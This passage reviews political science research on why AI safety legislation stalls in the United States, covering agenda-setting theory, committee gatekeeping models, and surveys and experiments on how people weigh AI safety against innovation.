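Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, applied the framework to AI in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023). He read 63 of the 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government listed as its key AI strategy papers, about 2,300 pages in all, and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames they contained. He wanted to know whether officials treated AI as traditional innovation policy, which is about growth, competitiveness and expert advice, or had moved to a newer approach built around social goals and public participation.

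| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents where it is the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 of 63 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 of 63 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 of 63 | 4 |

Innovation and ethics were mentioned nearly equally often, but ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements and to be less prominent in recommendations. Officials also often valued ethics as a means to other goals, such as building public trust in AI so that more people would adopt it.

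The most common policy problem in the documents was the need to realize AI's benefits. This matters for the innovation argument because, if officials define the problem as missed benefits, a rule that slows adoption makes it worse before anyone asks what the rule would prevent. Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents concerned subjects like technical advances, adoption and military competition. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest.

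Catastrophic risk rarely came up. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, appeared less than once per document on average, so Schiff left it out of his main list of problems. He also found few signs of the public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

He offers three tentative explanations. Sweeping reforms may have clashed with what American officials found acceptable. Officials may have preferred problems that seemed to have a technical fix. In 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards institute reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but added that it was "not clear how that should be done". Finally, agencies may have interpreted broad goals through their usual work, so the road safety agency was comfortable addressing vehicle crashes but not inequality.

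The study is limited because Schiff did all the labelling himself, nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, and they end two years before ChatGPT's release. His innovation frame covers any message that stresses AI's economic promise, even one from someone who wants strict rules. The study therefore shows what officials gave most space to, but it doesn't show that anyone kept safety proposals off the agenda by calling them a threat to innovation. Few people may have brought officials safety proposals in the first place.

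### Images and institutions

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain how powerful industries lose. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book that became *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, opens with reversals in how Americans saw nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous.

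Baumgartner and Jones explain changes in official attention through policy images and venues. A *policy image* is the set of ideas through which people understand an issue, and a *venue* is an institution with authority to decide it. When the image is favorable and only a few insiders have a say, an industry and its allies in government can hold a policy monopoly. One such monopoly, centered on the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled American nuclear policy for years, as *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* describes.

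Inside a policy monopoly, pressure for change produces counter-pressure, much as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets cold. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe how this balance can break down. The policy image worsens a little, and institutions that had stayed out of the issue claim a role in it. Some of them are hostile to the industry and draw attention to its faults, which damages the image further and attracts more institutions. In a 1991 article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, they called the end of this process "subsystem collapse".

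They trace the sudden changes to two habits. First, people attend to only a few aspects of a complicated issue at once, so a legislator can reverse her position when her attention moves, as in the testing example. Second, politicians watch each other because they have little time and prefer to spend it on bills that might pass. A legislator's effort therefore depends on what she expects her colleagues to do.

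Put into numbers, she works on a bill if

chance of success × value of success > cost of her effort

Suppose a legislator puts the benefit of an AI testing law at 10 and the effort of working on it at 2. If she gives the bill a 10% chance of passing, its expected benefit is 1, so she leaves it alone. After an alarming event, she thinks her colleagues will act and raises the chance to 40%. The expected benefit is now 4, so she joins in, which gives the next legislator a reason to join too. She may be no more worried about AI than before. Baumgartner and Jones argue that a focusing event can matter mainly because it changes what politicians expect of one another.

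The same calculation lets the innovation argument work on people who don't believe it. If an opponent convinces her that other senators will see the bill as anti-innovation, her estimate falls back to 10% and she drops the bill, even if she thinks the charge is nonsense. If enough senators reason this way, they can kill a bill that most of them would have voted for.

Attention fades, but the institutions that politicians create while it lasts usually remain, often with a mandate to consider only one side of a problem. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Small Business Administration, for example, would assess the same AI bill differently. An office set up to promote AI may therefore keep treating safety as a secondary issue long after the enthusiasm that led to its creation has faded.

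Baumgartner and Jones concede that researchers don't understand well how a neglected aspect of an issue becomes prominent. The nuclear power, pesticide and tobacco industries all lost their policy monopolies, so these cases are better evidence of how such monopolies collapse than of how often they do.

### When voters are not paying attention

Few voters follow the rules on corporate takeovers, though managers care about them a great deal. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studies the politics of those rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and compares them with executive pay, which voters do notice. Organized managers largely got to write the rules where voters were indifferent. The closing chapter summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

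Pepper Culpepper defines the salience of an issue as "its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", as quoted in the blog post *Quiet politics* (2011). He argues that managers win disputes over low-salience issues because they have skilled lobbyists and because legislators defer to their expertise. Campaign donations play little part in his explanation. A company knows what a reporting rule would cost it, but a legislator usually doesn't, and she has little reason to check if no voter is asking about the rule.

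Public support for a policy is different from public attention to it. If 75% of voters favor mandatory testing but only 2% would change their vote over it, the issue is popular but quiet, and on Culpepper's account business should still do well.

Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. American Affairs reports that he found the Chamber tended to lose unless the public supported it. Issues that unite all of business are often ones that voters notice, which gives politicians a reason to resist business.

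The relationship may run in both directions, however. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (Morgan and Ibsen 2021) introduces a set of articles arguing that people create salience and that it is not a fixed property of an issue. If so, an issue may be quiet partly because companies have kept it quiet. Looking back after a decade, Culpepper thought quiet politics was still thriving, though populist politicians had made more of business policy noisy.

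For AI, this suggests that a warning about innovation should have the most influence in a dispute over something like the definition of a covered model, and the least in a televised argument about catastrophe. Warning that America could lose a race to China is an awkward case because it encourages voters to care about the issue, which may reduce the advantage the industry has when they don't.

### A committee chair and a testing bill

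One person can stop a bill even when attention to the issue is high. Suppose a legislature can set the strictness of AI testing anywhere from 0 to 10, and current law is at 2. Members can freely amend any bill that reaches the floor. The bill ends up at 6, the median member's preference, because a majority prefers 6 to any other number. A committee chair, whose own preference is 4.5, decides whether to release the bill.

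He prefers 4.5, but he can only get 6 by releasing the bill or 2 by holding it. He releases it because 6 is closer. If weeks of hearing about lost start-ups move his preference to 3.5, he holds the bill instead, because 2 is now closer.

| Chair's preference | Distance from current law (2) | Distance from the floor's result (6) | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Releases the bill |
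| 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Holds the bill |

The floor majority still wants 6 but gets 2, the current law. The chair can truthfully say that he still wants a stricter law than the present one. The outcome depends on whether his position is above or below 4, the midpoint between current law and what the floor would pass, so his moving from 6 to 5 would have made no difference.

The bill may do better if the argument persuades everyone. If the median member also moves, from 6 to 4.5, the chair at 3.5 is 1 away from what the floor would pass and 1.5 away from current law. He therefore releases the bill, and the legislature passes a weaker law instead of none.

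The result also depends on the rules for amendments. If members could only accept or reject the chair's version, he would offer 3.5, and the median member at 6 would accept it over 2. The innovation argument would then have weakened the bill from 4.5 to 3.5 without stopping it. Political scientists often teach this reasoning with Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (1978).

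The example assumes that strictness is the only thing in dispute, that the chair knows what the floor will pass, and that he cares only about the final law. It leaves out the second chamber and the president. It also assumes that nobody can bypass him, but often they can. In the House of Representatives, members can sign a discharge petition to bring a bill to the floor without the committee's consent. Sponsors can also attach the text to a must-pass bill, or try to move the subject to a different committee, as Senator Hickenlooper did when he proposed a select committee on AI.

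In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), Shepsle and Weingast argue that the ability to block a bill at the start cannot by itself explain why committees are powerful, because devices like the discharge petition can get around it. They attribute much of that power to the end of the process, when a conference between the two chambers settles their differences and committee members get another chance to shape or stop the bill.

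A majority that dislikes a chair's decision could also take away the chair's power, and Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu ask why majorities seldom do. One answer in the literature is that members trade control over the subjects they care about most. Another is that the full chamber wants specialists and defers to them as long as their decisions stay close enough to what most members want. If the second answer is right, a chair who holds back a bill that most members badly want risks losing power.

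### Other reasons a bill stalls

A safety bill can fail for reasons unrelated to innovation, the simplest being a crowded legislative calendar. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as the selection of one idea among competing alternatives, and a bill can lose that competition to a budget deadline even if no one opposes it. If crowding explains the failures, safety bills should do about as badly as other bills with similar sponsors, including bills to subsidize AI. But leaders still have to choose which bills to leave out, and they may leave out a safety bill because of the claim that it would hurt innovation.

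Partisanship may also explain why a bill stalls. Party leaders may keep it off the floor because it divides their own members or would give the other side a victory. If so, the bill's chances should change when control of the chamber changes, regardless of whether opponents call it a threat to innovation. The effect of partisanship is hard to isolate, because the parties also disagree about what regulation costs.

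Some bills may stall because they are badly written. According to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, proposals do better when they are technically feasible, reasonably cheap and compatible with officials' values. A bill that requires "safe" models without saying how to test them is not ready. If drafting is the obstacle, a better draft should advance even if opponents still call it a threat to innovation.

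Finally, legislators may have rejected the rule on its merits. If so, good evidence that it costs little, or a cheaper version, should win some of them over. The gatekeeping example doesn't help identify these legislators, because the chair makes the same calculation at 3.5 whatever moved him there.

### What each account predicts

Several of these explanations will fit almost any single failure. They differ more in what they lead us to expect in three situations:

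| Explanation | After a focusing event | When the public already favors a rule | When opponents move the issue elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams and windows | Fast action if a finished proposal exists, otherwise little | Helps, but only alongside a recognized problem and a ready proposal | Sponsors may have to soften up a new set of officials |
| Image and venue | Either little change or a rush of institutions into the issue | Little change while the old image and venue last | Policy can reverse although opinions stay the same |
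| Low public attention | Business loses influence while voters are watching | Business can still win if voters care more about other things | Opponents gain if the new place is less visible |
| Gatekeeping | No change unless the chair changes his mind or fears blame | No change | The result depends on the new gatekeeper |
| Crowded calendar | The bill moves up the queue | Little change | The bill joins a new queue |
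| Partisanship | Each party blames a different cause | Leaders act if their own voters insist | The result follows party control |
| Weak drafting | A rushed bill runs into trouble over details | Little change | The same flaws cause trouble again |
| Honest disagreement | People who learned something from the event change position | Support grows only among those who take the public as a guide | Officials with similar views reach similar conclusions |

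A focusing event, such as the AI agent attacks of July 2026, is most informative about why a proposal has stalled when a finished bill already exists. If voters are watching and a committee still holds the bill, the delay can't be due to a missing proposal or public indifference, and a gatekeeper or party leader is a likelier cause. Public anger can also get the bill released without changing anyone's view of AI. The chair at 3.5 is only one point better off with current law than with the floor's result, so he will release the bill if the blame for blocking it would outweigh that one-point advantage.

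Polls alone are weak evidence that the industry has suppressed an issue. If most voters support AI safety testing but no law requires it, the industry could have kept the issue off the agenda, or voters could rank it low among their concerns. Researchers also need to know how much voters care about the issue.

Opponents of state AI laws have often tried to move the issue to Congress and have it pre-empt the states, that is, bar them from making or enforcing their own rules. A state that rejects a bill does nothing to stop the next state from passing one, whereas a federal law can stop them all, and a few gatekeepers in Congress can then hold back any stricter federal rule. Opponents have this reason to prefer Congress even though a warning about lost investment ought to work better in a state capital, since Baumgartner and Jones found state and local governments generally more receptive than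 the federal government to policies that promote investment. If the change of venue is what matters, a proposal that passed in several states should stall in Congress even where its members hold much the same views on safety and cost as the state legislators who voted for it.

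## Experiments and surveys with legislators and the public

When a legislator drops an AI bill, outsiders usually can't tell whether the argument that it threatens innovation changed her mind. Researchers can test the effect of such an argument by sending one message to a random half of a group and a different message to the rest. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the message. Ordinary surveys can show whether people want rules that officials have not passed, but not what causes those opinions.

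### Emails to state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to run an experiment on American state legislators, which they reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar that December.

The researchers wrote six versions of the email, combining three kinds of content with two frames. Some offices received a story, others received factual information from experts, and a control group received only background on the think tank. For each kind of content, one version stressed economic and geopolitical competition, while the other stressed social and ethical effects. One story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because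 of facial recognition. They then recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had engaged, 13.4% of the offices that received stories would have.

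Offices responded equally to the economic and ethical frames, and Schiff and Schiff say this held in both parties. The experiment could still have missed a one-point advantage for the economic frame, though not a five-point one. If about 10% of offices engaged and half of all offices received each frame, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±1.4 percentage points.

This is evidence against the idea that legislators only listen when someone talks about growth or China. However, the researchers measured engagement with emails rather than action on bills, and opening an email is a very early step. A click takes almost no effort, whereas a legislator who sponsors a testing bill has to answer whoever calls it a threat to innovation. The experiment also didn't test the claim that regulation harms innovation. The economic emails used what Daniel Schiff calls an innovation frame,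 and a legislator could click on a story about China because she wanted either fewer rules or better ones.

Offices in better-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The second result suggests that outside groups have the best chance of being heard before a legislature has settled on an approach. Many legislatures had not settled on one in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Far fewer are undecided now, so the same emails might get a different response today.

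### What local officials want

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities before and after ChatGPT appeared. They questioned 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

| Share who think AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
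| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Over the same year, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The researchers say they cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT for either change.

Across the two years, 62% of these officials expected AI to be good for American innovation in the coming decades, and 72% favored regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Many must have held both views, so expecting AI to help innovation does not by itself make an official oppose regulation.

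Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's risks and benefits but differed more on what to do about them. In terms of the expectancy-value formula, they may have agreed on much of what AI would do but weighted those effects differently. They may also have disagreed about what regulation would cost, which the survey did not cover. Evidence about the cost could bring them closer together if they disagree about it, but probably not if they differ only in their weights.

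Local officials don't write federal AI law. Of those surveyed, 57% thought they were unlikely to make any AI-related decisions in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one. Supporting regulation in general is easier than supporting a particular bill after a company has explained its objections.

### Messages that praise AI

Experiments on citizens have mostly tested whether good news about AI makes people less keen to control it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, combined short texts with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, and 55% among those who read one about AI ending humanity. A single sentence is a weak treatment, though, and a full article or a year of speeches might have a larger effect.

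Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested a message closer to the argument about China. They told all their American respondents that an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries investing billions of dollars. Some then read a short news article, which took one of three forms:

- a national security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
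- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity

Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinion. It led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect. That may be because the introduction had already told everyone, including the control group, about the race, so the experiment measured only what the article added. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules for companies. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

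For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited 2,142 Americans online. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more in combination with other policies. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. A control group read neither text. Respondents then gave their views on scales from −100 to +100.

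The positive text raised people's belief in AI's environmental benefits by about 20.5 points but lowered their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 4.2 points. Average support in the control group was 41.7, so people who read the positive text still clearly favored stricter regulation on average. The negative text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points.

According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the positive text had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time. The fall was significant among people told that the information came from a news article, but not among those told that it came from a scientific study. The result is suggestive at best, and it concerns environmental rules rather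 than rules against catastrophe.

The largest of these experiments, and the most relevant to how issues reach the agenda, is reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, while a control group read none. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

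In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions about it. The statements changed these answers as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
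| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The optimistic statement therefore made people slightly less likely to want government action or to say they would ask for it. An effect like this could keep an issue off the agenda without anyone blocking a bill. But the fall in demand for intervention was not significant (p = 0.095) in a simpler test that does not adjust for respondents' age, work and other characteristics. The fall was largest in the United States, at 5.7 points, and close to zero in Italy, although the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

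Respondents who read any of the three statements, including the optimistic one, were slightly more likely than the control group to choose stronger regulation of AI and social media or breaking up big technology firms from a list of specific policies. Perhaps any statement about AI from a politician, even an optimistic one, reminds people that there is something to regulate.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The influence of a single statement evidently fades, but companies and politicians repeat their statements, and an experiment with one exposure can't measure the effect of years of repetition.

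### The missing experiment

None of these messages said that a safety rule would slow innovation. No known published experiment has tested the effect of this claim by showing some people a proposal and others the same proposal with a warning that it would slow innovation. Some related experiments exist, including two German ones in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* that compare presenting AI in terms of progress with presenting it in terms of risk. But these two examine how people judge AI as a source of scientific information, not what people think of rules for AI.

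Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on the public. Researchers could describe a bill that requires developers to test their most powerful models before release. One group would read only the description, a second would also read that the bill would drive start-ups abroad, and a third would read that warning followed by a reply. To separate the effect of framing from that of new information, the researchers would ask what harm respondents expected from the bill, how much that harm mattered to them, and whether they supported the bill.

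Legislators are harder to study, but *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) studied them in a setting closer to a real decision than the email experiment did. Zelizer randomly assigned members of a state legislature to receive research on proposals then before them. He explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he wanted to see how information about a bill changes a legislator's position. Researchers could use the same design for AI bills and vary the warning about innovation, though it would be hard to justify giving working legislators a claim that might be false.

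There are also too few members of Congress. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the share who support the bill and *d* is the smallest change in that share that researchers want a good chance of detecting. If 60% support the bill and the warning might lower that by 5 points, each group needs about 1,540 people. An online survey can manage that easily. Congress has 535 voting members, so two groups would have about 267 each, and even if every member took part, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 12 points. An argument that moved one member in twenty could decide a close vote without any experiment on Congress picking it up.

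### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the AI safety movement make a similar claim about its own framing. They argue that attention is limited, so talk of human extinction distracts the public and officials from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. An opinion piece in Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about existential risk. One possible reason, it suggests, is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms.

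If the critics are right, the extinction frame may keep inconvenient demands from getting attention, an effect that its opponents attribute to the innovation frame. Baumgartner and Jones's findings on limited attention give the critics some theoretical support.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits, then asked participants how worried they were about different dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe,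 whichever headlines they saw.

The researchers had no obvious wish to help the safety movement. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the result, criticizes Emma Hoes for describing fears of extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. According to the University of Zurich, she concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

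That is good evidence against critics' usual claim, which is about public concern. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee with one free hearing date has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software, while a voter can worry about both. Testing for crowding out among officials would mean checking whether hearings, staff time and bills devoted to present harms fall when those devoted to catastrophic risk rise.

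### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Polls often find that people want AI to be safe, but it is more useful to know what they choose when they cannot have everything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

They used a conjoint experiment, a method in which people choose between invented packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

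- its purpose, either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

Respondents said which proposal in each pair they preferred. Because the computer combined the features at random, proposals aimed at safety were no more likely than the others to come from governments or to be international. If people chose them more often, the purpose must have been the reason. The method also makes the researchers' interest less obvious, since respondents don't have to say outright that innovation matters less than safety.

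Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The 12-point gap understates the preference, however, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, and there the purpose could not affect the choice. All of the gap comes from the other four-sevenths:

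12 / (4/7) = 21 points

When people chose between a proposal for safety and one for innovation, they chose safety about 60% of the time.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favored safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference, which is surprising given how much American parties disagree about regulation. This may be because the question did not mention any party, politician or existing bill.

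People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs leaned toward safety less strongly than everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, officials may give more weight to innovation than their voters do, even without lobbying, because legislators and their advisers mostly come from this group.

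Every option in this experiment was a form of regulation. Respondents who picked safety over innovation were choosing between purposes for a rule, and they were not told that the safety rule would slow anything down. They might have chosen differently if the rule had come with a drawback. The experiment therefore shows what people want AI rules to achieve, but not how many would stop supporting a safety rule after hearing that it threatens innovation.

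### Polls that mention the cost

In a March 2025 poll by the American firm Change Research, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters agreed that "the government should have strict rules to make AI safe and fair", even if that "slows innovation". Only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased AI risk. A majority of Republicans favored regulation.

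In the same survey, 65% of voters said that trying to preserve America's lead over China in AI was a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. That share and the share who wanted strict rules add up to 127%, so at least 27% of voters must have wanted both.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports the firm's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead over China, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Swartz presents this as a reply to Donald Trump, Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who have all used the argument about China.

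These questions come close to testing the threat-to-innovation frame, because they include the opponents' argument and most people still support strict rules. But they have no comparison group. If 80% of voters would support strict rules when the question doesn't mention innovation, then adding "even if it slows innovation" lowers support by 18 points, to 62%, which is a large effect even though a majority remains in favor. If only 63% would support them without those words, the effect is almost zero. Change Research could measure the effect by leaving the words out for a random half of its respondents.

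AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, asked them: "Which aspects of life should AI regulation protect? Choose your top three aspects." Human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came second in four of them, while Danes and the Dutch put national security ahead of it.

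Many people in Japan, South Africa and the United States chose technological innovation, one of the possible answers, and apparently saw it as something that regulation should protect. Both sides of the usual argument instead treat regulation and innovation as opposites and disagree only about which matters more. But people could choose three answers, so they didn't have to give up innovation for safety.

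AlgoSoc also asked people how far they agreed with six statements about regulation. Respondents generally rejected the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. But they also tended to agree that only high-risk systems should be regulated, and many were ambivalent. Supporters and opponents of broad AI laws could therefore each fairly cite parts of the survey.

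### How far to trust a forced choice

People will answer survey questions about things they have hardly considered. When Battiston and colleagues asked people how systems such as ChatGPT work, only 24% chose the right answer from three options, fewer than would be expected from guessing. Many of the same people then expressed views on AI policy, and those views may not be firm, even if they are sincere.

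Some respondents also pay little attention. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, about 39% failed a demanding attention test, and people chose the first proposal in a pair about 56% of the time, whatever it contained. Random assignment limits the resulting bias because safety and innovation appeared first equally often. The preference for safety was also slightly stronger among people who passed the test. An ordinary poll question has less protection, since inattentive respondents can add to the lead of strict rules if that option always comes first.

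The wording of a question also matters. "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair" presupposes that the rules would work, which opponents dispute. It also combines safety with fairness, so someone who cares only about biased hiring software counts as a supporter. But "even if it slows innovation" presupposes the opponents' main claim. That makes the question less one-sided, but a voter who doubts either claim has no way to say so.

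The more serious problem is that "slows innovation" has no size. One voter may imagine a delay of a week and another the loss of an entire industry. Suppose that 62 voters in 100 accept strict rules in principle, but that 25 of them would tolerate a delay of no more than a month in new AI products, another 22 would tolerate up to six months, and the remaining 15 any delay at all. Support for an actual rule would then depend on how long it delayed things:

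| Delay caused by the rule | Voters in 100 who support it |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 62 |
| Three months | 37 |
| One year | 15 |

A pollster who asked only about "slowing innovation" could report 62% in every row. Such a majority is therefore good evidence that most people do not treat innovation as an absolute limit on regulation, but weak evidence about whether they would support a particular bill after hearing both sides describe its costs.

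These results still deserve some weight, because the surveys come from different organizations and use different methods, and most of them show a preference for safety. If that preference came only from one badly worded question, it should have disappeared in the conjoint experiment. It was smaller there but still clear.

### Whether the public has accepted the argument

These survey results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, that companies and their allies have used the innovation argument to shape what people want (Lukes's third dimension of power) and taught the public to put innovation first. If they had, most people should by now consider safety rules too great a burden, but a 62% majority supports strict rules even if they hinder innovation.

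Lukes's third dimension of power could work in a weaker form, since people can want strict rules while assuming they will never be adopted. None of these surveys measured whether respondents thought a safety law was achievable or had ever considered asking for one. Questions about these points would test Lukes's idea better than another question about whether safety matters.

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed on the petition website. Power may have nothing to do with this gap. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will do, and here they had to finish the questionnaire and follow a link before they could sign. Still, a politician who looked only at signatures would see far less demand than one who read the poll.

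A claim of non-decision first requires evidence that a demand existed, and these surveys partly provide it. They show a widespread wish, at least when people are asked, for AI rules that put safety first. They do not show demand for any particular proposal, such as SB 1047's requirements or a 90-day wait between models. Nor do they show that the innovation argument keeps officials from acting on that wish. If it does, it must work mainly by influencing the officials themselves, through their beliefs about the costs of regulation or their fears about what companies and colleagues will do.

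## Who makes the argument and whom officials echo

If the innovation argument works mainly on officials, it may appear in what they say. Researchers have examined records such as congressional social media posts, members' questions to witnesses at hearings and letters from companies to members. Others have interviewed people who watch lobbying closely or have counted lobbyists and news stories.

This section distinguishes between the argument's use, reach and effect. A company uses the argument when it writes that a testing rule would slow research. The argument reaches a senator when she hears or repeats it. It has an effect only if she then treats the rule differently than she otherwise would have. The studies below provide a good deal of evidence about use, some about reach and very little about effect.

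### Tweets from the public and from Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether members of Congress follow the public's lead when they talk about AI. He collected tweets with the hashtag #AI, members' tweets about AI, and *New York Times* articles mentioning artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. A program searched each item for lists of keywords. An item with at least one innovation keyword counted as using the innovation frame, and it could also count as using the ethics frame or the competition with China frame.

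| | Items about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article has many more chances than a tweet to contain a keyword. The innovation frame is as broad here as in Schiff's study of federal strategy papers, so any tweet saying that AI will create jobs counts as using it.

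Schiff next counted the items for each week and compared the weekly totals. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, so public and congressional tweets would probably have risen together even if they were unrelated. He therefore used a model of week-to-week changes that lets part of an unusual week carry over into the next. He used it to estimate how many more tweets than usual Congress posted in weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual (a standard deviation measures how much the weekly totals typically vary).

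| Subject of the tweets | Extra congressional tweets that week | Increase over the usual number | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that public discussion influences Congress only when it is about AI in general or about innovation. If this is right, Congress responds to people on social media who are excited about AI's economic promise but not to those who worry about AI, which would matter a lot for safety proposals.

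But the gap between innovation and ethics is weaker than it looks. One result passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the other doesn't, which is not the same as showing that they differ. Schiff's main results compare each figure with zero, not with the other. The p-values imply standard errors of about 8.3 percentage points for innovation and 9.1 for ethics. The difference between the two results is 7.1 points, and if the estimates are independent, its standard error is

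√(8.3² + 9.1²) ≈ 12.3 points

That gives a margin of error of about ±24 points around a difference of 7. The estimates probably aren't independent, because one tweet can use both frames, and this could narrow the margin. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the margin would still be about ±11 points. The data are therefore consistent with Congress responding to ethics as much as to innovation, or even more.

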